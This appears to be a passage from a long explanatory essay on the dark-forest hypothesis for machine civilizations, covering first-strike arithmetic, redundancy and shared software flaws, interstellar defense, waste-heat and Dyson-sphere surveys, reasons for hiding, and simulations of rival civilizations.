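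A high chance of punishment doesn't necessarily make striking the worse choice, because waiting is dangerous too. If strikes use no resources and attacks are fatal, the strike condition implies that a civilization expecting a 30 percent chance of attack if it waits should accept an 18.5 percent chance of attack if it strikes. Korhonen never estimates the danger of waiting. His case for restraint relies on the Cold War, when some American planners proposed a preventive war against the Soviet Union before it could build a large thermonuclear arsenal. Their reasoning was similar to Liu's, and fear of retaliation was a major reason no such war took place. But the two superpowers could also talk to each other and watch each other's forces without long delays.

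### Would the survivors hit back?

A small force could do great harm. Korhonen calculates that a one-tonne probe moving at half the speed of light has as much energy as 3.3 billion tons of TNT, about half the yield he gives for the world's entire nuclear stockpile. A few survivors might also recover quickly by astronomical standards. At 1 percent annual growth, 5,000 people could become seven billion in about 1,400 years. Korhonen says it would take a little over 700 years, but that would require 2 percent growth. Either would be a short time for a civilization that planned to remove a threat forever. Machines that copied themselves into new hardware could recover faster if they still had factories.

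But survivors might not know who attacked them, or might prefer to stay quiet. Korhonen concedes that a counterattack could draw the attacker's attention again. Suppose some sites are certain to survive, but there is only a 10 percent chance that any of them finds the attacker and retaliates. With the usual onlookers, f is 0.145, the same as in the starting case, where a strike disarmed the target nine times out of ten. Thousands of surviving sites would add little deterrence if none was likely to respond.

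Identical copies make this problem worse because they tend to decide alike. If ten copies survive and all reason the same way, with a 30 percent chance of deciding to retaliate, the chance that any of them retaliates is still 30 percent. For ten colonies with different outlooks that decide independently, each with a 30 percent chance of retaliating, it is 97 percent. Publicly committing to retaliation before any attack would solve this.

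### A copier's own incentives

Redundancy also changes the copier's decisions about striking others, because it lowers d, the chance that an attack on the copier is fatal. The strike condition multiplies d by p − f, so a lower d reduces the danger of being attacked and the danger of retaliation by the same proportion, but it doesn't reduce the cost of the strike.

Suppose a civilization has a 30 percent chance of being attacked if it waits, and striking its neighbor carries the starting case's 14.5 percent risk. If every attack on it is fatal, striking raises its chance of survival by 15.5 percentage points. If it has 300 sites and an attack would destroy each with probability 0.99, the chance that an attack is fatal, d, falls to about 0.05, and striking raises its chance of survival by only about 0.8 points. A strike that reduces the value of its future by 1 percent is worthwhile in the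 first case but not in the second.

Korhonen reaches a similar conclusion by considering vulnerable civilizations. He thinks the most dangerous civilization may be one that can build weapons in space but has no colonies around other stars, because a civilization on one world or a few is easy to destroy and has the most reason to fear its neighbors. He also assumes a civilization with no reason to fear retaliation has little need to destroy anyone, since a neighbor too weak to retaliate is no threat.

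That assumption holds for strikes made out of fear. It is less convincing if a civilization has something else to gain, because having many copies also makes attacking less dangerous. Suppose a neighbor poses no threat, but its star system would add 1 percent to the value of the copier's future, after subtracting the resources used in the war. A civilization that any attack would kill should leave this neighbor alone, because it would be accepting a 14.5 percent risk of death for a 1 percent gain. With d at 0.05, the risk of death is only about 0.7 percent, so the gain outweighs the risk.

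A strike that uses few resources can remain attractive even if fear is the only motive. If k is zero, d has no effect on the decision, and the copier should strike whenever p exceeds f. As the civilization grows, V grows too, so a strike may use a smaller share of it. If 300 star systems contribute equally to V, a strike that uses 1 percent of one system's value takes only about 0.003 percent of the whole, far less than the 0.8 percentage points of survival it gains. At a thousand systems with independent chances of survival, d is so small that the gain is less than the share of V the strike uses. Redundancy therefore favors restraint only if, as the civilization grows, its chance of being destroyed falls faster than the share of its value that a strike uses.

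Retaliation can also deter without being fatal. Korhonen cites an estimate that the ability to hit any ten cities would deter both the United States and Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 7.9 percent of the population, and he infers that a credible threat might need to destroy only 1 to 10 percent of what the attacker has. A machine civilization that could restore lost minds from backups might regard the same damage as mainly a loss of hardware, and a neighbor would then have to threaten much more to deter it. If the civilization valued each running copy as an individual life, the human estimate would be a more reasonable guide.

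### When one flaw is enough

The thousand-site calculation assumes that each site's survival is independent of the others'. That may be roughly right for physical weapons, but identical copies run the same software, so a hostile broadcast of the kind Naudé imagines could exploit the same weakness in all of them.

If a single software attack has a 30 percent chance of disabling every copy, s is at least 0.3 however many sites there are. With the usual onlookers, f is about 0.71 at a thousand sites, compared with nearly 1 if the copies fail independently. The copies remain useful, since f is only 0.06 for a single site. To bring the risk back down to 14.5 percent, as in the starting case, the attacker would need software with a 90 percent chance of disabling every copy.

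For the copier, however, the flaw means d can't fall below 0.3 either. In the example with a thousand systems, striking would then raise its chance of survival by nearly 5 percentage points and reduce the value of its future by about 0.001 percent. A civilization that has spread widely but suspects it has a shared flaw may therefore have the resources to strike and be frightened enough to do it.

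The civilization could protect itself by using several designs. If each of two designs has an independent 30 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that both fail is 9 percent and f rises to about 0.91. With three designs, f is about 0.97. But machines can't find errors by comparing copies whose designs differ on purpose, so the civilization needs another way to confirm that the copies all still want the same things.

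Isolation is another defense. A site that accepts no outside code can't be infected by a hostile program sent by radio, though it can't receive repairs or improved versions either. A shared flaw also makes it riskier for a civilization to show a neighbor its code as proof of peaceful intentions.

### More sites to find

Each additional site gives others another chance to discover the civilization. Suppose, again for illustration, that every site has a 0.1 percent chance of being discovered over some period, and that an attacker who discovers one can trace and attack them all. In the table, each site independently has a 1 percent chance of surviving the attack.

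| Sites | Chance that someone discovers at least one | Chance that an attack destroys them all | Chance of discovery and destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 10% | 37% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.004% | 0.003% |

As this civilization spreads to more sites, its danger rises until it has about a hundred and then falls, but it needs more than 600 to be as safe as it was with one. A flaw shared by all the sites would remove this eventual benefit. With a 30 percent chance that one attack disables every site, the danger at a thousand sites is about 19 percent, nearly two hundred times what it was with one.

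These figures assume that an attacker who finds one site can trace all the others. If finding one site reveals nothing about the rest, the attacker can't use it to destroy the whole civilization. A civilization that expects enemies therefore has a reason to make its sites hard to trace from one another, for example by limiting the information each site holds about the others. That would also make it harder for the sites to coordinate, warn each other or compare their copies for errors.

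### Attack and defense at a distance

The chance that a weapon destroys a site depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in interstellar war. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren (2025) considers a war between two neighboring galaxies, each controlled by a civilization with fully developed technology. He argues that if both are equally capable and equally paranoid, the attacker would have to use far more matter and energy than the defender, and could almost never destroy the defender completely. Beren warns that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about particular points.

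In a 2026 recording for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Wiblin explains the reasoning using three weapons. A laser beam arrives without warning but can't change direction. Between galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart, it would arrive five million years after the light used to aim it left the target. Fast projectiles can steer toward a moving target, but they travel more slowly than light, so the defender may see them coming and then needs only to push them slightly off course. Invasion ships have to slow down at their destination, which makes them easy to see and hit. As a defense, Wiblin recommends moving out of fixed positions around stars into billions of habitats on random, changing orbits, and keeping hidden weapons for a counterattack. He acknowledges that this would use energy less efficiently than large structures around stars.

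The advantage is smaller between neighboring stars. A habitat that changes its velocity by one kilometer per second can end up 17 light-years from its predicted position after five million years. At a distance of 50 light-years, the attacker's information is only a century out of date when its beam arrives, and the same habitat can be about 21 times the Earth-Sun distance from its predicted position. Aiming at it is still nearly hopeless. The shorter warning is a more serious problem. A projectile traveling at 90 percent of the speed of light arrives less than six years after the light from its launch, compared with more than a quarter of a million years between the galaxies.

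An anonymous critique, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, objects that a laser beam would spread out much more over intergalactic distances than Beren assumes. If so, the attacker's fastest weapon is weaker than Beren thinks, and the defender is safer.

*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that present-day conflict in space rewards whoever takes the initiative. This could increase the incentive to strike first, though deterrence and arms control could reduce the danger. Satellites are close to their attackers and follow predictable orbits, so they lack the distance and unpredictability that protect Wiblin's scattered habitats.

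The writer Gwern makes a related comparison between nuclear and conventional war. Before nuclear weapons, armies couldn't land large forces wherever they liked, a single battle rarely destroyed the enemy, fortifications could hold out, and a country could see its rivals mobilizing for weeks. Nuclear weapons weakened all these protections at once. Dispersal most clearly restores the protection against being destroyed in a single attack, but it doesn't restore the warning time against a laser.

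Self-copying also gives the attacker a new weapon. Wiblin thinks an attacker would do best to slip self-replicating machines into the defender's territory, where they could multiply and fight without long delays. The defender would have to find nearly all of them, even while under bombardment. Such machines would have more places to hide in a dispersed civilization, though it could also watch for them from more locations.

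If Beren's argument holds, two widely dispersed machine civilizations would have little reason to attack each other, since neither could finish the war and both would suffer heavy losses. The likely result would be a stable patchwork in which each galaxy belongs to whoever settled it first, which Wiblin contrasts with the dark forest. Beren allows for exceptions if an attacker hates the other civilization enough to accept a ruinous war, or finds a young civilization that has not yet prepared its defenses.

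### When copies become neighbors

A copy sent to another star may diverge from the original because its experiences will differ. Korhonen expects interstellar colonies to be very independent if travel and communication stay difficult, and to make their own decisions about war. He applies his whole analysis to relations between colonies and their home worlds as well as to relations between species. A civilization that spreads out to protect itself from unknown neighbors could therefore create new ones.

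If each of a thousand colonies has a one-in-a-million chance per millennium of turning against the others, the chance that at least one does so over a million years is about 63 percent. Such a colony could be a more capable enemy than an unrelated civilization, because it might know where its relatives live and which flaws they share. Korhonen adds that members of the same species compete most directly for the same habitats. A Nautilus article on his work reports that some people who think alien attacks are very unlikely expect wars in space to be among ourselves.

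Torres (2018), in the Nautilus article *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, fears that the danger of human extinction could rise rather than fall after people colonize the universe. Torres compares an interstellar government to a police force that arrives three weeks after a robbery, because distance would stop any central authority from responding to conflicts in time. Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, also names conflict as one of three main kinds of risk, some of which could outweigh all the benefits of humanity's future. Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replies that Torres's picture is largely flawed and worries that such arguments will delay space settlement.

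Torres's fear and Beren's optimism both depend on how well attacks work. Distance keeps an authority from intervening, but it also gives a prepared colony time to scatter or deflect some weapons. If defense is as strong as Beren thinks, well-defended colonies could be fairly safe even without law enforcement, though distance would protect them much less if one colony could disable the others through a shared software flaw.

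Divergence can also discourage attacks on outsiders. Korhonen thinks the third parties most likely to notice a strike are offshoots of the attacker's or the victim's species, because advanced species are probably rare and relatives are likely to stay in contact. The attacker's relatives would have reason to object, because a colony willing to exterminate strangers might turn on them next, and a victim that retaliates might not distinguish between colonies. Like any watchful onlookers, they therefore raise the threshold for striking.

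A machine civilization could answer Torres in a way a human government can't, by stationing a copy of the same law-enforcing AI in every colony. Each copy could act without waiting for orders, but this works only as long as the copies don't diverge too. Ivliev instead assumes that the civilization that launched the probes keeps the authority to shut down any of them. A shutdown order would reach a probe 50 light-years away at least a century after the behavior that prompted it. An enemy that learned how to give the order could use it against every site.

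## Could a machine civilization hide, and would it choose to?

However many copies a civilization has, it is safer if no enemy ever finds it. But hiding has drawbacks, and for a machine civilization many of them come from physics. It can stop sending radio signals, but any energy it uses will give off heat that could reveal it.

### Waste heat

A computer that draws a kilowatt releases a kilowatt of heat. A civilization that ran its machines on the entire output of a star would have to get rid of as much heat as the star produces, or the machines would overheat. In space, almost the only way to do this is to radiate the heat away. The physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out in 1960 that a civilization that surrounded its star with energy collectors would therefore glow in the infrared. Astronomers call such a structure a *Dyson sphere* and the glow *waste heat*.

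More efficient computers would produce less heat, but only down to a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Erasing a bit means setting it to zero whatever its value was before. This merges two possible states into one, and the laws of thermodynamics require the surroundings to gain at least as much disorder as the memory loses. The heat released per bit is therefore at least

kT ln 2,

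where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 K, slightly above the temperature of empty space, it is a hundredth of that. In principle, a computer can avoid erasing anything during a calculation by keeping enough information to run every step backward, but it still has to erase the errors that build up.

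A civilization with a fixed amount of computing to do can become both more efficient and harder to see by running cold. If it uses the energy it saves for more computing, it gives off as much heat as before. With the Sun's entire output, it could erase ten times as many bits per second at 30 K as at 300 K for the same amount of heat.

It could try to make that heat less conspicuous. The heat a surface radiates per square meter is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature, so a radiator at half the temperature needs sixteen times the area to shed the same heat. A cooler surface also radiates at longer wavelengths. The table gives the size of a spherical radiator that sheds the Sun's entire output. An astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

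| Temperature | Wavelength of strongest glow | Radius | Most bits erased per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 10 micrometers | 1.7 AU | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 100 K | 29 micrometers | 15 AU | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 30 K | 97 micrometers | 170 AU | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ |
| 3 K | 1 millimeter | 30,000 AU | 1.3 × 10⁴⁹ |

The last row allows for the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which warms everything in space to at least 2.7 K.

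A larger radiator shifts the heat to wavelengths that fewer telescopes cover, but the total power stays the same. At one kilogram per square meter, the 30 K radiator would also have about three times the mass of all the Sun's planets combined. A civilization could instead point its radiators away from one neighbor, but then it would look brighter from other directions, and it can't know where undiscovered civilizations are.

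Using less energy is a much simpler way to hide. A civilization that used a millionth of the Sun's output would still have about 20 million times as much power as humanity uses, and its waste heat would be fainter than the glow of the dust around many ordinary stars.

### What infrared surveys have found

Astronomers have looked for waste heat from whole galaxies and from single stars. Ivliev cites the G-HAT survey, which searched data from NASA's WISE infrared telescope for galaxies where civilizations had turned a large share of the starlight into heat. The survey found no obvious cases.

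Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, examines individual stars. In 2024 its astronomers reported seven possible Dyson spheres among about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years. All seven were M dwarfs, which are small, dim, red stars. Each was unusually bright at 12 and 22 micrometers, as if something at 100 to 300 K had absorbed 7 to 17 percent of its light and re-emitted it as heat. Dust around a young star can do this too, but these stars showed no obvious signs of youth. Follow-up work added three more candidates.

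The heat could also have come from distant galaxies almost directly behind the stars. WISE's images at these wavelengths are too blurred to separate a star from a galaxy a few arcseconds away (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere*, confirmed this for candidate G. A radio source more than 5 arcseconds from the star turned out to be the active center of a background galaxy.

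*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) examined the other nine candidates. It checked whether the infrared glow was centered on the star and searched deeper images for faint objects nearby. Only candidates D and I showed no obvious sign of a background source.

In 2025, the James Webb Space Telescope, which resolves much finer detail than WISE, observed candidates D and E. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, report a background galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere at the estimated temperature would lie within about 1 AU of its star, far too close for even this telescope to distinguish the two. The galaxies supplied most of the light at 10 and 15 micrometers, and neither star showed clear signs of excess heat of its own.

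| Candidate | Evidence by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| D, E, G | Background galaxy confirmed |
| B, C | Significant evidence of a background source |
| A | Suggestive evidence of a background source |
| F, H, J | Marginal evidence of a background source |
| I | No obvious sign of a background source |

Candidate D also showed no obvious sign of a galaxy in the archival data, but its heat came from one. Candidate I's clean result is therefore only weak evidence that its heat comes from the star.

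The original team estimated that chance alignments would explain only a minority of the candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues show why this estimate was wrong. About 12 stars in a million should have a suitably bright galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. The team applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE detected at both 12 and 22 micrometers, which gives two or three alignments. But some stars may have entered that group only because a background galaxy made them look bright enough. For all 5 million stars, the same rate gives about 60 alignments. That figure is too high, because other checks would have rejected many of these galaxies, but chance alignments could still easily explain all seven candidates.

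These searches are also much less sensitive to cold radiators. WISE's longest wavelength was 22 micrometers, where a 30 K radiator is about 34,000 times fainter than a 100 K radiator that gives off the same total heat. A survey that could detect the warmer one at 1,000 light-years could detect the colder one only out to about 5 light-years, slightly farther than the nearest star. PRIMA, a space telescope proposed for the 2030s, could survey about a quarter of the sky at 24 to 45 micrometers. At 45 micrometers, the 30 K radiator is only about 15 times fainter than the 100 K one. But natural dust also glows at low temperatures, so astronomers would still have to tell radiators from dust.

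### Quiet without fear

A civilization might be hard to see for reasons unrelated to enemies, such as moving somewhere cold, where computing takes less energy. Milan Cirkovic and Robert Bradbury argued in 2006 that advanced machine civilizations would migrate toward the outer galaxy, where there is less starlight to warm them. If the move let a radiator run at 10 K instead of 20 K, for example, each joule could erase twice as many bits. That's a small gain for a journey of tens of thousands of light-years, but a patient civilization might think it worthwhile. Searches that concentrated on the crowded inner galaxy would miss it.

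In his transcension hypothesis (2012), John Smart expects civilizations to turn inward instead of spreading outward, as they pursue ever denser and more efficient computing, eventually at densities close to those of black holes. This would make a civilization small, but not necessarily dim. If a computer the size of the Earth used the entire output of the Sun, its surface would need to be about 60,000 K to radiate the heat away, hotter than almost any star. A dense civilization would therefore be easy to overlook only if it used little power or put its heat somewhere else, such as into a black hole.

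In 2017, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Cirkovic proposed the aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer equivalent of hibernation. The universe cools as it expands, and Landauer's limit falls with the temperature. A civilization that wants to do as much computing as possible might therefore store its energy, become dormant, and wake in the very distant future. Sandberg and his colleagues estimated that the same energy would then allow about 10³⁰ times as many computations.

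Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that this argument gets the physics wrong. The calculation assumes that a computer can get rid of unwanted information only by heating the cosmic background. But the universe today contains many systems that are far from maximum disorder, and a computer can transfer its disorder to those instead. The simplest example is a blank memory. Moving an unwanted bit into it frees one bit in the computer and uses up one bit of blank space, at any temperature. The total amount of such space limits how much a civilization can erase, and waiting doesn't increase it.

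If they are right, a civilization that sleeps gains nothing of this kind from the delay, and meanwhile stars radiate away energy it could have used. A civilization that wanted to save its fuel would have reason to take stars apart before sleeping. The billions of stars still shining in the Milky Way show that nobody has done this here on a large scale.

None of these motives requires a civilization to attack its neighbors, and two of them would tend to move it away from others. A sleeping civilization, however, would need guards that stayed awake, because its plan fails if someone else uses up its resources over the next trillion years. It would also have some reason to stop a neighbor that started expanding, even a friendly one.

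### Rational AI and quiet backups

Popov, writing in Russian in May 2026, suggests another reason for a quiet galaxy. According to Ivliev's summary, the argument is that civilizations hand more of their major decisions to AI as they become more complex. If the main motives for building a galactic empire are prestige and romance, rational AI will have no reason to build one, and large-scale expansion won't happen.

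In June 2026, Ivliev accepted this point about prestige but replied that rationality depends on goals. An AI with no interest in an empire might still want to preserve its civilization's knowledge, observe living planets or survive a disaster at home. Small automated probes could do all of this while communicating rarely, using little local material and staying off living worlds. Ivliev expects the probes' copying to be controlled and regularly checked, because machines that multiplied freely would also endanger their makers.

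His figures suggest that the cost would be small. A 10-kilogram probe traveling at 1 percent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of

½ × 10 kg × (3 × 10⁶ m/s)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules.

This is about as much energy as sunlight delivers to one square kilometer in nine hours at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Ten thousand such probes would need about as much energy as humanity uses in six hours. These figures exclude the losses in any real engine and the energy needed to slow down at the destination. Even if those raised the total a thousandfold, it would still be less than humanity uses in a year.

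At this speed a probe could cross the galaxy's disc in about 10 million years, and Ivliev estimates that one civilization could fill its reachable neighborhood in roughly the same time. That is about 0.1 percent of the galaxy's age, so a delay of a few million years wouldn't matter. The larger uncertainty is whether the machines would work at all. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from space industry that could maintain and expand itself without humans, and stresses that nobody can predict this with confidence.

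He treats a backup as worthwhile if the probability of a catastrophe at home, multiplied by the value of what the backup would save, exceeds the cost of sending it. This leaves out the risk that the backup attracts an attack. Suppose a civilization has a 1 percent chance of a natural catastrophe over some period and backups would let it survive one. It should send them if doing so adds a 0.2 percent chance that an enemy finds and destroys everything, but not if it adds a 2 percent chance. A civilization that took the dark forest seriously might therefore refuse to send any backup that an enemy could trace. Neither Popov nor Ivliev considers this reason.

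Popov's argument also has to hold for almost every civilization to explain an empty sky. Ivliev points out that civilizations needn't share values, and that AI may increase those differences instead of removing them. If a thousand civilizations decide independently, and each has a 99 percent chance of never expanding, the chance that none expands is only about 1 in 23,000. For that chance to reach 50 percent, each would need a 99.93 percent chance of never expanding.

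### What hiding gives up

A civilization that hides by using only a millionth of its star's output leaves almost all of that energy unused, and how much this matters depends on its goals. If its utility is proportional to energy, hiding gives it a millionth of the utility of living openly, so it would choose to live openly even if only one in 100,000 open civilizations survived. A civilization with satiable goals might lose almost nothing by hiding. If it needs only a hundred-millionth of the star's output to be half satisfied, a millionth gives it 99 percent of its maximum utility, and it would hide if living openly reduced its chance of survival by more than about 1 percent.

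Unused resources also remain available to rivals. Hanson and three co-authors examined this in 2021 with a model of "grabby aliens", civilizations that expand quickly, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilizations from arising there. The model has three parameters: how fast these civilizations expand, how often they appear, and how many difficult evolutionary steps precede them. Part of the evidence they use is that humanity appeared early in the universe's history, because if grabby civilizations will eventually fill most of space, a species like ours can appear only before they arrive.

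Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. We would see none of them yet if they expand at close to the speed of light. Leaving aside the expansion of the universe, a civilization that starts a billion light-years away and spreads at 90 percent of light speed would reach us only about 110 million years after its first light. At half the speed of light, we would have a billion years of warning and would be more likely to see one coming.

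A civilization that visits every star for its resources will find a hidden neighbor without having to detect it first. Concealment protects against a hunter who has to pick out a target, but it only delays discovery by an expander. By the time the expander arrives, the hidden civilization may be far weaker because it has used so few resources. A long time horizon increases this risk, because it gives the expander more time to arrive.

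A recent calculation suggests how rare expanding civilizations would have to be for hiding to remain safe. According to Rambler's *Ограничение на число разумных цивилизаций во Вселенной может измениться*, a Russian news report, the astrophysicist David Kipping modeled self-spreading technology that moves between galaxies at 10 percent of the speed of light. If such technology could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, it would need to arise in only about one galaxy in a million to fill half the universe by now. At nearly the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. We might live in a rare untouched region, since observers like us couldn't have evolved elsewhere, but Kipping found that this requires rather finely tuned values.

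Thrift would have to hold for every civilization separately. Unlike the other explanations, the dark-forest argument can account for the few civilizations that expand anyway, because hunters could destroy them. But the hunters would have to act early. If a hunter is 500 light-years from a civilization that has just begun to expand, the hunter's weapon can't arrive until at least 1,000 years after the expansion began. By then, an expander moving at 1 percent of the speed of light has gone 10 light-years and may have reached about ten other systems. At 10 percent, it has gone 100 light-years and may have reached 10,000. To strike sooner, hunters would need to be close by or already have weapons near every promising star.

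### Light that nobody can call back

A civilization that decides to hide can't take back the signs it has already sent. Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for more than 2 billion years, and NASA plans to use its Habitable Worlds Observatory to look for the same gas on planets around other stars. A distant civilization with a good enough telescope could have listed Earth as a living world long before humans existed. Radio signals have been leaving Earth for about a century and have passed most of the 10,000 or so systems that Ivliev counts as targets. Most of these signals are very weak at such distances, but we can't know how large anyone else's receivers are.

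An AI-successor civilization could be exposed by signals its makers had already sent. Suppose the makers were easy to detect for 300 years before their machines took over and went quiet. An observer 1,000 light-years away would receive all 300 years of signals, starting 1,000 years after the first was sent. If it checked each star only once every 10,000 years, it would have a 3 percent chance of looking at the right time. An observer that watched constantly, as a patient machine civilization easily might, would catch every signal its instruments could detect.

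Going quiet could even attract attention. An observer that noticed a planet's heavy radio traffic stop would have to consider that the inhabitants had died, moved to better technology or started hiding, and it would already know where to send a probe.

Unlike its makers, a machine civilization can leave their home planet, which the old signals point to, and could move its important sites elsewhere. This would protect it from an attacker that relied on those signals, but not from one that also searched the surrounding systems.

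### What silence is evidence for

A frightened civilization, an efficient one and an empty planet might all look the same from Earth. Suppose four possibilities each start with a 25 percent chance: no civilization is nearby, one is hiding out of fear, one is quiet for other reasons, or one is loud. Suppose also that the first three would always produce the silence we observe, while a loud civilization would have a 10 percent chance of escaping notice so far. The silence then raises each of the first three to about 32 percent and lowers the fourth to about 3 percent. Hiding out of fear is now more likely than before, but no more likely relative to the other two quiet possibilities, and further silence of the same kind would not change that.

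If no other civilizations exist, we also don't need a shared motive or strategy to explain the silence. Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that the Fermi paradox largely disappears once we properly account for uncertainty. Estimates of how often life and intelligence arise differ by many orders of magnitude. Multiplying one middling value for each factor in the Drake equation may give a galaxy full of civilizations, but it leaves out the possibility that one or two of the factors are extremely small.

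"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example with nine unknown factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars. Each factor averages 0.1, so multiplying the averages by the number of stars gives an expected 100 civilizations. But when the factors are drawn at random many times, about 21 percent of the simulated galaxies have none, because a few small factors can make the product tiny. Using ranges based on the scientific literature and on its own assessment of that literature, the paper finds a 53 to 99.6 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 39 to 85 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

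These figures are only as reliable as the ranges they are based on, particularly the one for the origin of life. But they mean an empty sky doesn't need a special explanation such as universal hiding. De Visscher's simulated galaxies were also mostly empty when life rarely began.

Hanson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Assuming loud civilizations grow out of quiet ones, we should expect at least one other quiet civilization to have ever been active in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations become loud. Ivliev objects that expansion itself may be quiet, in which case not seeing an expanding frontier is weaker evidence that none exists.

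Ivliev still thinks the simplest explanation is that no old civilization capable of such expansion arose close enough to reach us, since it would probably have left probes in the Solar System. But a quiet probe would be very hard to find, and he calls searches for alien artifacts underdeveloped. If there were an even chance that a probe is here, and searches so far had a 1 percent chance of finding it, their failure would lower the chance only from 50 to 49.7 percent. A careful survey of the Moon, the asteroids and other places where a small object could last for millions of years would be a much better test. If that survey had a 90 percent chance of finding a probe, finding nothing would lower the estimate to about 9 percent.

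Other discoveries could distinguish between motives for silence. Cold radiators clustered in the outer galaxy would support Cirkovic and Bradbury. The remains of a planet that someone had clearly attacked would support Liu. A confirmed Dyson sphere would be evidence against the dark forest if astronomers could show that it was old, because its builders would have survived in plain sight for a very long time.

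## What do simulations and tests of current AI models show?

Nobody has observed a meeting between civilizations from different worlds, so researchers have studied artificial encounters. Some have programmed simulated civilizations that hide or attack according to fixed rules. Others have asked language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to play the leaders of rival states or civilizations.

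### Overtaking in a universe without delays

*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates two civilizations that can't communicate. Each one's technology level rises along an S-shaped curve, and a higher level lets it see and strike farther. At each step, one of the two can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack destroys a target that is weaker and within range, and otherwise fails. A destroyed civilization loses 1 unit of utility and starts again from nothing. The simulation has no light delay and no outside observers, so a strike by the stronger side is nearly as safe as in Naudé's game.

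The most important variable is the penalty for attacking. It represents moral reluctance, because Kuusela and Roy assume that the weapons themselves take negligible resources. About a quarter of all actions were attacks when there was no penalty, rising to about half when attacking brought a small reward. With a penalty, attacks almost disappeared.

Kuusela and Roy conclude that selfish civilizations always create a warlike universe. But when attacking carried no penalty, the attacks may have had little to do with fear. By their estimate, the stronger civilization attacked on about half of its turns, and its victim was usually so weak that the attacker foresaw no benefit from attacking. A civilization that saw attacking and doing nothing as equally good, and chose between them at random, would also attack about half the time.

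Another experiment tested fear more directly. In it, a stronger civilization must choose its next action when facing a weaker one that may soon overtake it. Its choice depends on what it assumes about the weaker civilization.

| Assumption about the weaker civilization | If attacking is free | If attacking costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| It acts at random | Always attacks | Attacks more often the surer it is that the other will overtake it |
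| It is rational and has the same attack cost | Always attacks | Never attacks |
| It is rational, with an even chance of being selfish | Not tested | Attacks in up to 23% of runs |

A neighbor that acts at random is very dangerous once it is stronger. If it picks evenly among its three actions and gets half the turns, it has a one-in-six chance of attacking at each step and an 84 percent chance of attacking within ten steps. A rational neighbor that dislikes attacking is much safer, because once it has overtaken its rival, the rival can't threaten it and it has no reason to attack. The rival can predict this while it is still stronger and leave the neighbor alone. A selfish neighbor has no aversion to attacking, so the danger returns if the neighbor might be selfish.

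In this experiment, reasoning about other minds prevented attacks by civilizations that disliked attacking, although the paper's title says that such reasoning reinforces the trap. Uncertainty about the neighbor's intentions caused some of these attacks to return.

The 23 percent figure has a margin of error of almost 25 percentage points. But in the four settings where the stronger civilization was most confident that its neighbor would overtake it, it attacked in 14 to 23 percent of runs, or about 20 percent on average. If the four errors are independent, the margin on that average is about 12 points, so the effect is probably real. These rates cover only a single move. A civilization that waits now can still attack before its neighbor catches up, so the chance of war could be much higher.

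A civilization that loses 1 unit by being destroyed and 0.1 by attacking would accept up to a 10 percent risk to its own existence to avoid destroying a neighbor once. Kuusela and Roy call such civilizations "weakly universalist", meaning that they care a little about others, but this is more concern than the label suggests. Many human governments would probably not accept that much risk to spare a neighbor.

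Uncertainty also encouraged hiding. The weaker civilization hid about 30 to 50 percent of the time when it thought its stronger neighbor might be selfish, and at most 8 percent of the time when it knew the neighbor disliked attacking. Both civilizations always know that the other exists and where it is, which Kuusela and Roy list among their biggest assumptions. *First Attack, Final Offensive* shows how much the results can change when a civilization can't be sure who else is nearby.

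### Strikes that take time and attract attention

Two simulations by changkun include light delay and the risk that others notice an attack. In the first, a hundred civilizations compete under natural selection. Each inherits whether it broadcasts and whether it strikes those it finds. A fixed share are hostile and always strike. A failed strike provokes a counterattack, and any strike may reveal the attacker to everyone else. Survivors with more peaceful contacts leave more offspring.

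With 10 percent of civilizations hostile and strikes that succeed 70 percent of the time, broadcasting fell from 70 percent of civilizations to 5 percent or less in all twelve runs. The habit of striking nearly disappeared too, falling to 2 percent or less. This was surprising because in changkun's two-player game, a civilization with no idea what its neighbor will do should strike at these odds. But in the simulation, most of the civilizations that a striker found had not found the striker, so killing them removed little danger. The strike condition also favors not striking if p reflects the actual threat, because only 10 percent of civilizations are hostile, while 30 percent of strikes fail.

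Striking persisted when 30 percent of civilizations were hostile, 95 percent of strikes succeeded and no other civilizations could see the strikes. Even then, the share of non-hostile civilizations that struck ranged from 15 to 85 percent in eleven of the twelve runs. When no civilizations were hostile and there was enough to gain from contact, most kept broadcasting.

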